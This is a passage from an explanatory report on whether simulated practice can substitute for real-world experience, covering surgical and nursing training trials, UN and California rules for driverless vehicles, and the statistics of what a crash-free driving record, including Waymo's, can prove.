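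A 2023 study by Higgins and colleagues compared ratings of residents' real operations from the three months before and after they passed. Second-year residents' supervision ratings improved, as did fourth-year residents' performance ratings. But residents kept operating during those months, so they would probably have improved anyway. A third study measured residents' confidence. As the statement describes them, neither of these two studies tests whether residents with higher scores go on to operate better.

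Residents' independence depends more directly on a newer system, in which supervising surgeons assess them during individual encounters with real patients. For each type of operation, supervisors record how far they would trust the resident to do the work, with "practice ready" as the highest level. In their joint statement, Seymour and colleagues propose using these assessments to find out whether residents who pass the simulated test early do better than those who pass late.

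### Replacing half of nurses' clinical hours

Nursing schools in the United States wanted credit for simulation because more programmes were competing for a limited number of hospital placements. State regulators received requests to replace clinical hours with simulation but had little evidence on which to decide. Their national body, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), therefore ran a large trial, described in *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014).

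The trial began in autumn 2011 at ten nursing schools. The researchers randomly assigned 847 students to one of three groups for their entire two-year course. Students in the control group could spend at most 10% of their clinical hours in simulation. In the other two groups, simulation replaced 25% or 50% of those hours. Students practised on computerised manikins and with actors playing patients, and a trained instructor led a discussion after each scenario. An oversight board reviewed the data throughout and could recommend stopping the trial.

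| Measure | Control | 25% simulation | 50% simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 268 | 293 | 286 |
| Withdrew or were withdrawn | 9.3% | 11.9% | 19.2% |
| Score on final knowledge test | 69.1% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Instructors' overall rating at graduation, out of 10 | 8.20 | 8.29 | 8.34 |
| Students' own rating at graduation, out of 10 | 7.83 | 7.78 | 8.23 |
| Passed the licensing exam first time | 88.4% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
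| Managers' overall rating after six months at work, out of 10 | 8.60 | 8.37 | 8.55 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the knowledge test, the licensing exam, or the overall ratings by instructors and managers. Hayden and colleagues concluded that high-quality simulation can replace up to half of clinical hours.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, because a study can fail to detect a difference that exists. On the licensing exam, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% group runs from about 7.5 percentage points worse than the control group to about 5 points better, so a large deficit is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

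The 50% group also lost about twice as many students as the control group. Of those who left, 31 no longer wished to take part, compared with 7 in the control group. If weaker students were more likely to leave, the results would make simulation look better than it was. But the 50% group had the lowest rate of failed courses, so there is no clear sign that this happened.

The follow-up evidence was even weaker, with usable manager ratings at six months for only 242 nurses, or 29% of the students who had started. Managers may have known which group a nurse had been in, and nurses had to forward the survey themselves, so weaker nurses may be underrepresented. One difference did appear at work, where 21% of the control group had taken charge of a shift within six months but only 5% of the 50% simulation group had. The researchers couldn't adjust for differences between workplaces, so it's hard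 to know whether employers had noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings.

Students in the 50% group also rated themselves significantly higher at graduation than the other students, although their instructors saw no difference. Hayden and colleagues suggest that constant feedback had made them more confident. The extra confidence could be harmless, or it could make a new nurse slower to ask for help.

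Simulation may also have used time more efficiently than the trial's hour-for-hour exchange suggests. A student often played the nurse only once a day, for 15 to 30 minutes, and watched for the rest of the session. Either a short, well-run exercise teaches as much as several hours on a ward, or the final measures weren't sensitive enough to detect what the students had lost.

The trial tested simulation only as training. Instructors also scored students during the simulated scenarios, but the researchers didn't use those scores as outcomes, so the results don't show whether a nurse who does well in simulation will do well on a ward. For an AI system that has finished training, the important question is whether good performance in simulation predicts good performance in real use.

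### How regulators changed their rules

The trial had a large effect on US regulation. According to NCSBN (2024), more than 60% of jurisdictions now refer to simulation in their rules for approving nursing programmes, and over a third allow it to replace up to 50% of clinical hours. Many of them previously had no rule on simulation. The 50% limit is the largest share the trial tested.

Hayden and colleagues attached conditions to the 50% figure, including enough formally trained staff and realistic equipment. The ten schools were also unusual in that they had applied to take part, already had the necessary facilities, and had licensing-exam results at or above the national rate. A state that allows 50% simulation at any school without checking these conditions is relying on a result that may not apply to that school.

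The UK is more cautious. The regulator, the NMC, requires student nurses to complete at least 2,300 hours of practice, of which at most 600 (26%) can be simulated, up from 300. RCNi's *Simulated learning hours double for students' clinical practice* reports that universities need the NMC's approval to use the higher limit. The NMC's *Evaluation of simulated practice learning in pre-registration nursing programmes* says the regulator collected monitoring reports from 19 institutions that used it.

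The total number of hours is also disputed. The Royal College of Nursing's *NMC education reform plans* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NMC dropped a plan to cut the minimum length of a nursing degree from 4,600 hours to 3,600. The college had objected that the plan lacked evidence and that financial pressure was driving it.

Later that month the regulator approved a smaller change for midwives. From September 2027, courses can use simulation for skills that students rarely get to practise, according to Fitness to Practise News' *NMC approves changes to strengthen practice learning for future nurses* (2026). Aviation uses simulators for engine fires for a similar reason.

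### Supervision before and after graduation

In both professions, simulation replaces or supplements part of a training period in which someone more experienced is close by. The Yale residents operated next to a surgeon who could take the instruments from them. A resident who passes the laparoscopic test still works under supervision until training ends. UK student nurses still spend at least 1,700 hours in real settings, where they don't count towards the staff needed for safe care.

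The supervisor, like the safety driver in a robotaxi, reduces the harm from overestimating the simulator. Similar evidence about an AI system could support moving it from a test environment into supervised use, but would be a poor reason to remove the supervisor.

New nurses soon work with less supervision, though. Six months into their first jobs, the nurses in the American trial were caring for an average of eight patients per shift, and 12% had already taken charge of a shift.

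### Are exam scores and ratings good enough?

One objection to these studies is that none measured harm to patients, which is what regulators care about most. Their measures included exams, which test knowledge, and supervisors' ratings, which are opinions. In the nursing trial, instructors also gave all three groups average ratings of about 5 or higher on detailed measures that ran from 1 to 6, which left little room for a difference to appear.

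Ratings can also depend heavily on who gives them. Hayden and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which 90% of nurse educators thought their new graduates were ready for practice, but only 10% of nurse managers agreed. In the trial itself, instructors and managers gave similar ratings, which is some reassurance.

The surgical errors are a better proxy, because a burn to the wrong tissue is a physical event and the people counting errors didn't know who had trained on the simulator. But a small burn may heal without consequences, and the trial didn't follow the patients to find out.

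Measuring harm directly would take a much larger study. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of new nurses cause a serious injury in their first six months, and that poorer training would double this to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The American trial had six-month manager ratings for 72 to 86 nurses per group. Its managers' survey included two questions about errors, but the main results compare only ratings.

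The objection is right that nobody has shown simulation-heavy training to be as safe for patients. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the old hours, which also rest on little evidence. UK midwives, for example, must facilitate at least 40 births, but the Nuffield Trust's *Practice learning in nursing and midwifery education* (2024) found limited evidence on the right number. People the Trust consulted also thought that the quality of practice mattered more than its duration. When regulators let simulation replace clinical hours, they replaced one form of training that nobody had tested against patient harm with another, and they kept most of the supervision.

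## Do regulators of driverless vehicles count simulated miles?

Two sets of rules for driverless vehicles that appeared within two months of each other in 2026 treat simulated miles differently. California requires companies to drive a fixed number of miles on public roads before each new stage, and simulated miles don't count towards that number. Under rules from a United Nations forum, simulation, track tests and road tests all support a single safety case, provided the manufacturer can show that each test environment is credible. Neither set of rules lets simulated miles replace road miles at a fixed rate, whereas aviation rules let an hour on an approved device replace an hour in the air, up to a cap.

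### Three kinds of test, one safety case

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical standards for vehicles, adopted two related texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Supporters include China, the European Union, Japan and the United States.

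Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the draft of GTR 26. Under the draft, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, which means company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The manufacturer must also test virtually, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and keep reporting on the vehicles' performance after launch. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group, told the forum in March that the two drafts rely on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*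 (2026).

This approach lets a manufacturer choose the test that suits each claim. For a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the manufacturer could vary the pedestrian's speed and position thousands of times in simulation, measure on a track how quickly the real car brakes, and use road data to learn how often vans block the view.

### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

The UN rules require a credibility assessment of each simulation toolchain, the linked programs that generate the traffic, the sensor signals and the car's movements. The assessment checks whether the simulation is accurate enough to support the particular claim it is used for. An amendment to GTR 26, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to two weeks before the vote, requires the manufacturer to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. The manufacturer must also show that its virtual tools meet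 the credibility criteria that apply to every test environment.

For example, a hypothetical manufacturer might state that its toolchain covers dry city streets at up to 45 miles per hour, with adult pedestrians and cyclists, but doesn't reproduce the glare of a low sun in the cameras. The results could then support a claim about braking for pedestrians at midday, but not about driving at sunset. Without that statement, an assessor might see a million successful runs and not know that none of them included low-sun glare.

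An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance already has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains, and technical guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, also covers the subject. But that regulation requires a human driver to watch the road at all times and remain responsible for the car. Under the new rules, there may be no driver to catch a failure that the simulator missed, so safety depends more on the credibility assessment.

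Assessors also have no final guidance yet. A draft guidance document covers frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility and adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the forum may adopt it in March 2027. Some governments had wanted it earlier, while others thought that changing the timetable could jeopardise their national consultations. Until then, two authorities could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same simulator. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient authority's decision in one country affects roads in the others.

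### How authorities check the manufacturer's results

Authorities can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. According to a European Commission note from April 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor chooses test scenarios based on the automated feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and may also consider the system description and specific safety claims. The tests can take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. A test outside the domain can show, for example, whether a car designed for dry roads detects heavy rain and stops safely.

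Some confirmatory tests may be virtual, as long as they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. These tests can reveal that a manufacturer chose its scenarios selectively, but not that the simulator is wrong if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own toolchain.

A track test is better for finding that kind of error. If the assessor picks a scenario that the manufacturer has already simulated, the real result can be compared directly with the simulated one. A large mismatch would cast doubt on the manufacturer's other simulated results. GTR 26's provisions for confirmatory track tests apply only where someone conducts or requires such a test.

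### A standard for qualifying simulators

A manufacturer that wants to show its simulator is credible now has an international method for doing so. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes as the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, led the work. The standard qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels:

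- **Performance of the environment:** for instance, whether a simulated car takes as long to stop as the real one.
- **Process of development:** for instance, whether the developers test each new version of the simulator and record what changed.
- **Usage:** for instance, whether engineers stay within the conditions for which they have checked the simulator.

(The examples are illustrations and don't come from the standard.)

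Each level can fail even when the other two are sound. A simulator may match reality today, but next month's version may not if its developers don't control changes. And a well-built, accurate simulator of dry roads gives misleading results when an engineer uses it to test driving on ice. By including usage, the ISO standard addresses part of what aviation's device grades leave out.

Qualifying a simulator doesn't establish that the vehicle is safe, since a qualified simulator can produce trustworthy evidence that a car is dangerous. The standard can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. It may also need updating. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looked forward to it developing further to cover the latest simulation methods. Those methods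 probably include neural-network simulators.

### California's mileage minimums

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. The rules also allow driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more for the first time, including freight trucks.

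The minimums come from California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For a vehicle that will operate without a driver, they are as follows:

| Requirement | Light vehicles | Heavy-duty trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Miles without a driver, before commercial deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 |
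| Share that may come from outside California | None | Up to 400,000 in each phase |
| Miles after certain changes to the permit | 25,000 | 250,000, of which up to 200,000 from outside California |

Vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles in each case.

Simulated miles can't count toward California's mileage minimums because every minimum refers to autonomous miles "on public roads", and the rules define testing as operation on public roads. Miles on a closed course don't count either. California allows only truck companies to substitute other miles, and these must be real miles driven outside the state. A company that does this must give the DMV the same data on failures, collisions and hard braking that it would report for California miles.

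The rules set a minimum mileage but no passing score, much like the 25 supervised hours that remove a restriction from a new jet pilot's certificate. The DMV can still refuse to approve deployment for a company that has driven enough miles, because the company's testing must also satisfy the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### New miles after a change

A company with a driverless permit owes further miles if it wants to do any of the following:

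- operate at a different level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- enter a new geographic area
- change its days or hours of operation
- remove or change a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- add a different make or model of vehicle

For Nuro's robotaxis, whose permit covers two counties at up to 45 miles per hour, a move into San Francisco would be a change of area. Raising the top speed would by itself require new miles only if the new limit were above 60. A company in driverless testing has to drive the 25,000 miles with a safety driver back in the car, as in the previous stage, but it keeps its driverless permit for the old conditions. A company with a deployment permit can drive the miles with or without a safety driver.

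The list doesn't include new software. An update that takes the car onto a new type of road would require new test miles, but one that rewrites how the car responds to pedestrians on the same streets would not. Companies must report the software version of each test vehicle, so the DMV could ask about such an update. Still, the mileage rule gives more weight to a change of schedule than to a change in the software that drives the car. A company may release software far too often to drive 25,000 miles each time. Simulation seems most useful here, because engineers can run the old and new versions through the same scenarios overnight.

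### Simulation's remaining role in California

Before first testing its vehicles on a public road, a company must test them "under controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable" each operational design domain and reasonably determine that they are safe to operate there. Tests on a closed course would presumably meet the testing requirement, and virtual tests might count toward it. The rule sets no minimum amount of testing, and the company itself decides whether its vehicles are safe. Simulated practice therefore helps a car get onto the road with a safety driver, the stage where an error does the least harm.

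Simulation can also support the safety case, which every applicant must now describe to the DMV. The description covers 14 elements, including how the company tests for known and unforeseen dangerous situations. The deployment rules mention simulation by name only once, where they say that a company amending its deployment permit can support its updated safety case with data from "on-road testing or virtual simulation." The company still has to drive the extra 25,000 or 250,000 miles.

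None of the 14 elements is a check on the simulator's accuracy. California doesn't count simulated miles towards its mileage minimums, but it allows simulation results in the safety case without the explicit credibility assessment that the UN rules require. A company could fill this gap voluntarily by using the ISO standard, since applicants must follow relevant standards and best practices. The DMV could also ask for such a check when it reviews a safety case, without changing the mileage minimums.

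### Blind spots in each approach

An authority that follows the UN rules has to rely on the manufacturer's documents and its own ability to find faults in them. If a good simulator and a well-written safety case omit the same hazard, the authority could still approve the vehicle. Road tests are part of the evidence and may reveal the hazard, but the rules leave more room for judgement about how much driving is enough. Monitoring after launch should eventually find what the tests missed, though perhaps only after someone is hurt.

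California's regulators put more trust in driving on real streets, where cars encounter real pedestrians and weather, including hazards that no one has modelled. But 50,000 miles are far too few to measure how often a car causes serious injuries, and the driving conditions can be easy. Trucks must cover "all conditions" in which they are meant to operate. Light vehicles must drive throughout their operational design domain, but the rule doesn't specify how many of the miles must be at night, in rain or near schools.

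Safety drivers also leave gaps in the real-world record. If a driver takes over because a cyclist is wobbling, no one knows whether the car would have slowed down. The company can recreate the scene in a simulator and let the software continue, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator predicts both the car and the cyclist. Fully interpreting a real-world record may therefore require a credible simulator.

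California's rule is harder to game with a simulator that overstates a vehicle's safety, but the UN rules are better suited to rare dangers and frequent software updates. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum number of road miles, to expose the system to surprises, and a credibility assessment for every simulated result in the safety case.

### Objections from industry, unions and safety advocates

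Companies can object to mileage minimums because most miles are uneventful and teach little. The minimums also burden small companies more. With invented but plausible numbers, twenty trucks that each drive 500 miles a day finish 500,000 miles in 50 days, while two trucks need 500 days. The smaller company can't make up the difference with simulated miles, even if its simulator is excellent.

The best reply is that a company must drive many uneventful miles to encounter the unexpected, and that a minimum protects the public from a company that overrates its own simulator. The truck rule also reduces the burden by letting 80% of the miles come from other places. The objection is stronger against the extra miles required after small changes. A robotaxi company that wants to start service an hour earlier must drive another 25,000 miles, and a few thousand at the new hour would probably reveal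 more than the same number spread over the day.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes several other changes the industry won during the consultation. The department dropped a requirement for truck companies to list every route, which commenters had called burdensome, and kept permits at two years. It also clarified that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous".

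Truck developers mostly welcomed California's rules. In CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a Kodiak AI executive said the rules let innovation proceed. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026) reported that Aurora said it was encouraged. California had been losing ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for driverless trucks.

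Unions have objected to driverless trucks altogether. The Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, backed a 2023 California bill that would have required a trained human in every heavy autonomous vehicle. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the DMV then worked on rules to lift the existing ban (Mishra, 2026). If such a requirement were permanent, neither simulation nor a real-world record could justify removing the driver. That is consistent as a way to protect jobs, but it is harder to defend on safety grounds because it would apply even to a truck with a much better record than human drivers.

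The weaker safety argument, that heavy trucks need more evidence because they can do more damage, is persuasive, and California's rules reflect it. The state requires ten times as much mileage for trucks as for cars. It also bars trucks from carrying bulk liquids in tankers, oversize loads or cargo that requires a hazard placard, and from using most local roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

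Safety advocates have good reason to worry about what companies no longer have to report to the DMV. The old rules required companies to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system switched off or the test driver took over. Companies now have to report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. The DMV argues that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. This is partly right, since a company could lower its count by telling drivers to intervene less, which would be dangerous. But some precautionary takeovers prevent crashes that the car would have caused without any malfunction, and companies no longer have to report those unless they also involve something like hard braking.

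A related worry is that regulators will judge a description of a safety case without seeing the evidence behind it. The DMV can consult outside experts and ask for more information, and after granting a permit it can shrink a fleet, limit its hours or put a human back in the vehicle. These powers are useful only if the department has staff who know what to request. When the evidence is simulated, they would have to request proof that the simulator is accurate, because the rules don't require companies to volunteer it.

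### The US federal position

The federal government sets vehicle safety standards but doesn't approve each model before sale, and it leaves permits for driverless testing largely to the states. California requires driverless vehicles to meet the federal standards or have a federal exemption. The state's DMV notes that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems.

The United States supported GTR 26 at the UN. Its representative said in January 2026 that the country was proud of the work and intended to publish the draft for public comment. The text would bind American manufacturers only if regulators adopted it as a federal rule. Companies would then have to meet a national requirement for credible simulation, and states such as California might still demand real miles before letting the vehicles operate. Robotaxi companies in California already answer to two agencies,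 because the new DMV rules leave the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements unchanged (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*, 2026).

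## How much can a real-world record prove by itself?

How much a mileage minimum like California's can prove depends on how rare the event is. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, by far the longest record any robotaxi company has published, are enough to support a fairly clear conclusion about injuries but not yet any conclusion about deaths.

### What only traffic can reveal

Real traffic contains hazards that nobody thought to model. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and used to advise the federal road safety agency, gives examples in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the laser measurements that showed the true position. Cummings also describes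 phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. Developers hadn't anticipated it, and the cause was still unknown when she wrote.

Cummings concludes that companies should test "both in simulation but predominantly in the real world". She also argues that companies shouldn't police themselves, so a record of road testing that a company compiles and judges alone presumably wouldn't satisfy her.

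*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the argument more generally. Road hazards have a heavy tail, meaning there are very many kinds, each so rare that testers may never meet it. Some of this risk will probably remain when the car goes into service, so developers have to keep looking for it after that.

A record has two other advantages. It counts the crashes and injuries that regulators want to prevent, and it includes each hazard about as often as it really occurs. In their paper on scenario testing, Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary driving therefore tends to expose the faults most likely to cause failures in use. But they find that neither testing by miles driven nor testing by scenario is always better.

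Developers also find it harder to tune a car to real traffic than to a simulated test. Engineers can rerun a simulation every night and adjust the software until it passes, perhaps by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, but they can't rerun a day of real traffic. They can still make the real-world record look better, though, by choosing easy streets or comparing the car with unusually bad drivers.

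*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed proposed methods for reducing road testing. Several looked promising, but all had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Neither Cummings nor Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who often criticizes the industry's safety claims, holds that a good driving record is enough by itself to justify more autonomy. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that each software update and each change in the car's surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. The human crash rate also varies a lot, which lets companies pick a flattering comparison. And a good average can hide what he calls risk hot-spots, such as negligent driving in particular situations or a shift of risk from one group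 of people to another.

### The rule of three

To see how long a clean record has to be, suppose that a car has the same small probability p of causing a death in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the eight operations in the surgical example, setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

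(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50,000 miles, that bound is one death per 16,700 miles. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million miles. The bound is about 5,500 times that rate. The car is probably nowhere near that dangerous, but the record can't rule it out. A car a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver would still complete 50,000 miles without a death about 95% of the time.

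By the same formula, matching the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives this figure and estimates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Commoner events need much shorter records. The first three columns below come from Kalra and Paddock, and the last applies the rule of three.

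| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Bound after 50,000 event-free miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,500 times the human rate |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 times the human rate |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 times the human rate |

A record of 50,000 miles can't show that a car crashes as rarely as people do. It can show that something happens less than once in 16,700 miles, which is useful for frequent problems such as needless hard braking or stopping in the middle of a junction.

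These figures assume a perfect record, which no large fleet will have. After one death the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3, so the required distance grows from 275 million miles to 435 million and then 578 million. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take even more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement they would need 215 billion, though a large improvement would take far fewer.

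The formula also assumes that the miles are independent and that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when the traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars froze and jammed major intersections. Cars that share software can fail together from a single cause, so a fleet's clean miles are weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

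### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Engineers knew about this problem long before robotaxis. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing before use could not establish the reliability required of some safety-critical software. Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) concludes that substantial confidence in such a system has to come at least partly from other evidence.

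A clean record also guarantees little about future driving. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about the car and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After n miles without a failure, the probability of driving another m miles without one is n/(n + m). This is one half when m equals n, so a car that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have only an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one.

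Later researchers replied that assessors usually know something about a car before it drives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the record.

In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the record must multiply them by about 2.1. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than a human driver. Such a car would drive 69 million miles without a death about 47% of the time,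 and the very safe car would do so about 99% of the time. Since 99/47 is about 2.1, 69 million miles without a death are enough, which is a quarter of the RAND figure.

If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the record has to multiply the odds by 171. That takes 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

The shorter record therefore depends heavily on the starting belief, and 90% confidence that an untried car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues say this confidence might come from simulation and from checks on simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop. If the simulator is wrong, its error carries over into the conclusion drawn from real miles.

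A single death also changes the result drastically. With the same 90% starting confidence, Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor would need 3.9 billion miles with one death to support a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. The method is so strict because it allows for the possibility that, if the 90% confidence is justified, the car might be so safe that a death would be almost inconceivable. A death is then strong evidence for the pessimistic 10%.

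The record also loses value when the car moves to a new city. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and the assessor is 99% confident that it will be no more dangerous in a second. The car then needs another 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the car needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. This odd result arises because the method carries over the comparison between the cities but not the assessor's original confidence in the car's design.

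Even a long record can mislead if the log lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", the assessor would not know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor trying to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

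### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas. It excludes freeway driving from the human figures and weights those figures by where its cars drive, because denser districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported.

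Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent, with about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate.

The reductions in injury crashes differ a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
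|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes showed the least improvement and make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have fewer than human drivers, but they cover only one company and only collisions that injured someone.

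The under-reporting correction is an estimate, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. When Waymo announced the results on 24 September, it said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That claim is too strong, because 841 is the difference between an estimated human figure and Waymo's own count, so the true number could be lower.

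The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

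IIHS also found that federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates, however long their records are.

### What critics dispute

In Zipper's January 2026 article, when the record covered 127 million miles, several researchers said they were not ready to accept Waymo's conclusion. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo controls what it releases, and that it had mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo partly addresses the second point by excluding freeways, so that it compares driving on similar roads. But the result then applies only to city streets, and wouldn't justify removing the driver on a freeway. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos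 are safer than human drivers* defends the company's figures but concedes that outside analysis would be more credible, and the IIHS study has since provided some.

Koopman pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without a passenger, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. This probably explains part of the reduction in injuries. It can't explain why airbag deployments fell just as much, because Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

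Cummings objects that a company can't claim its car is safe without describing the "human babysitting" by remote staff, who help the cars in difficult situations. Waymo replied that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found that its remote assistance followed industry best practice, but that doesn't show how often the cars need help. If they often do, the record reflects the performance of the car and its helpers together, and it might not hold for a larger fleet with fewer helpers per car.

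The critics' case is strongest on deaths. By 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they directly caused. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because a fatal collision between two human drivers counts once against the miles of both vehicles, whereas Waymo's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars.

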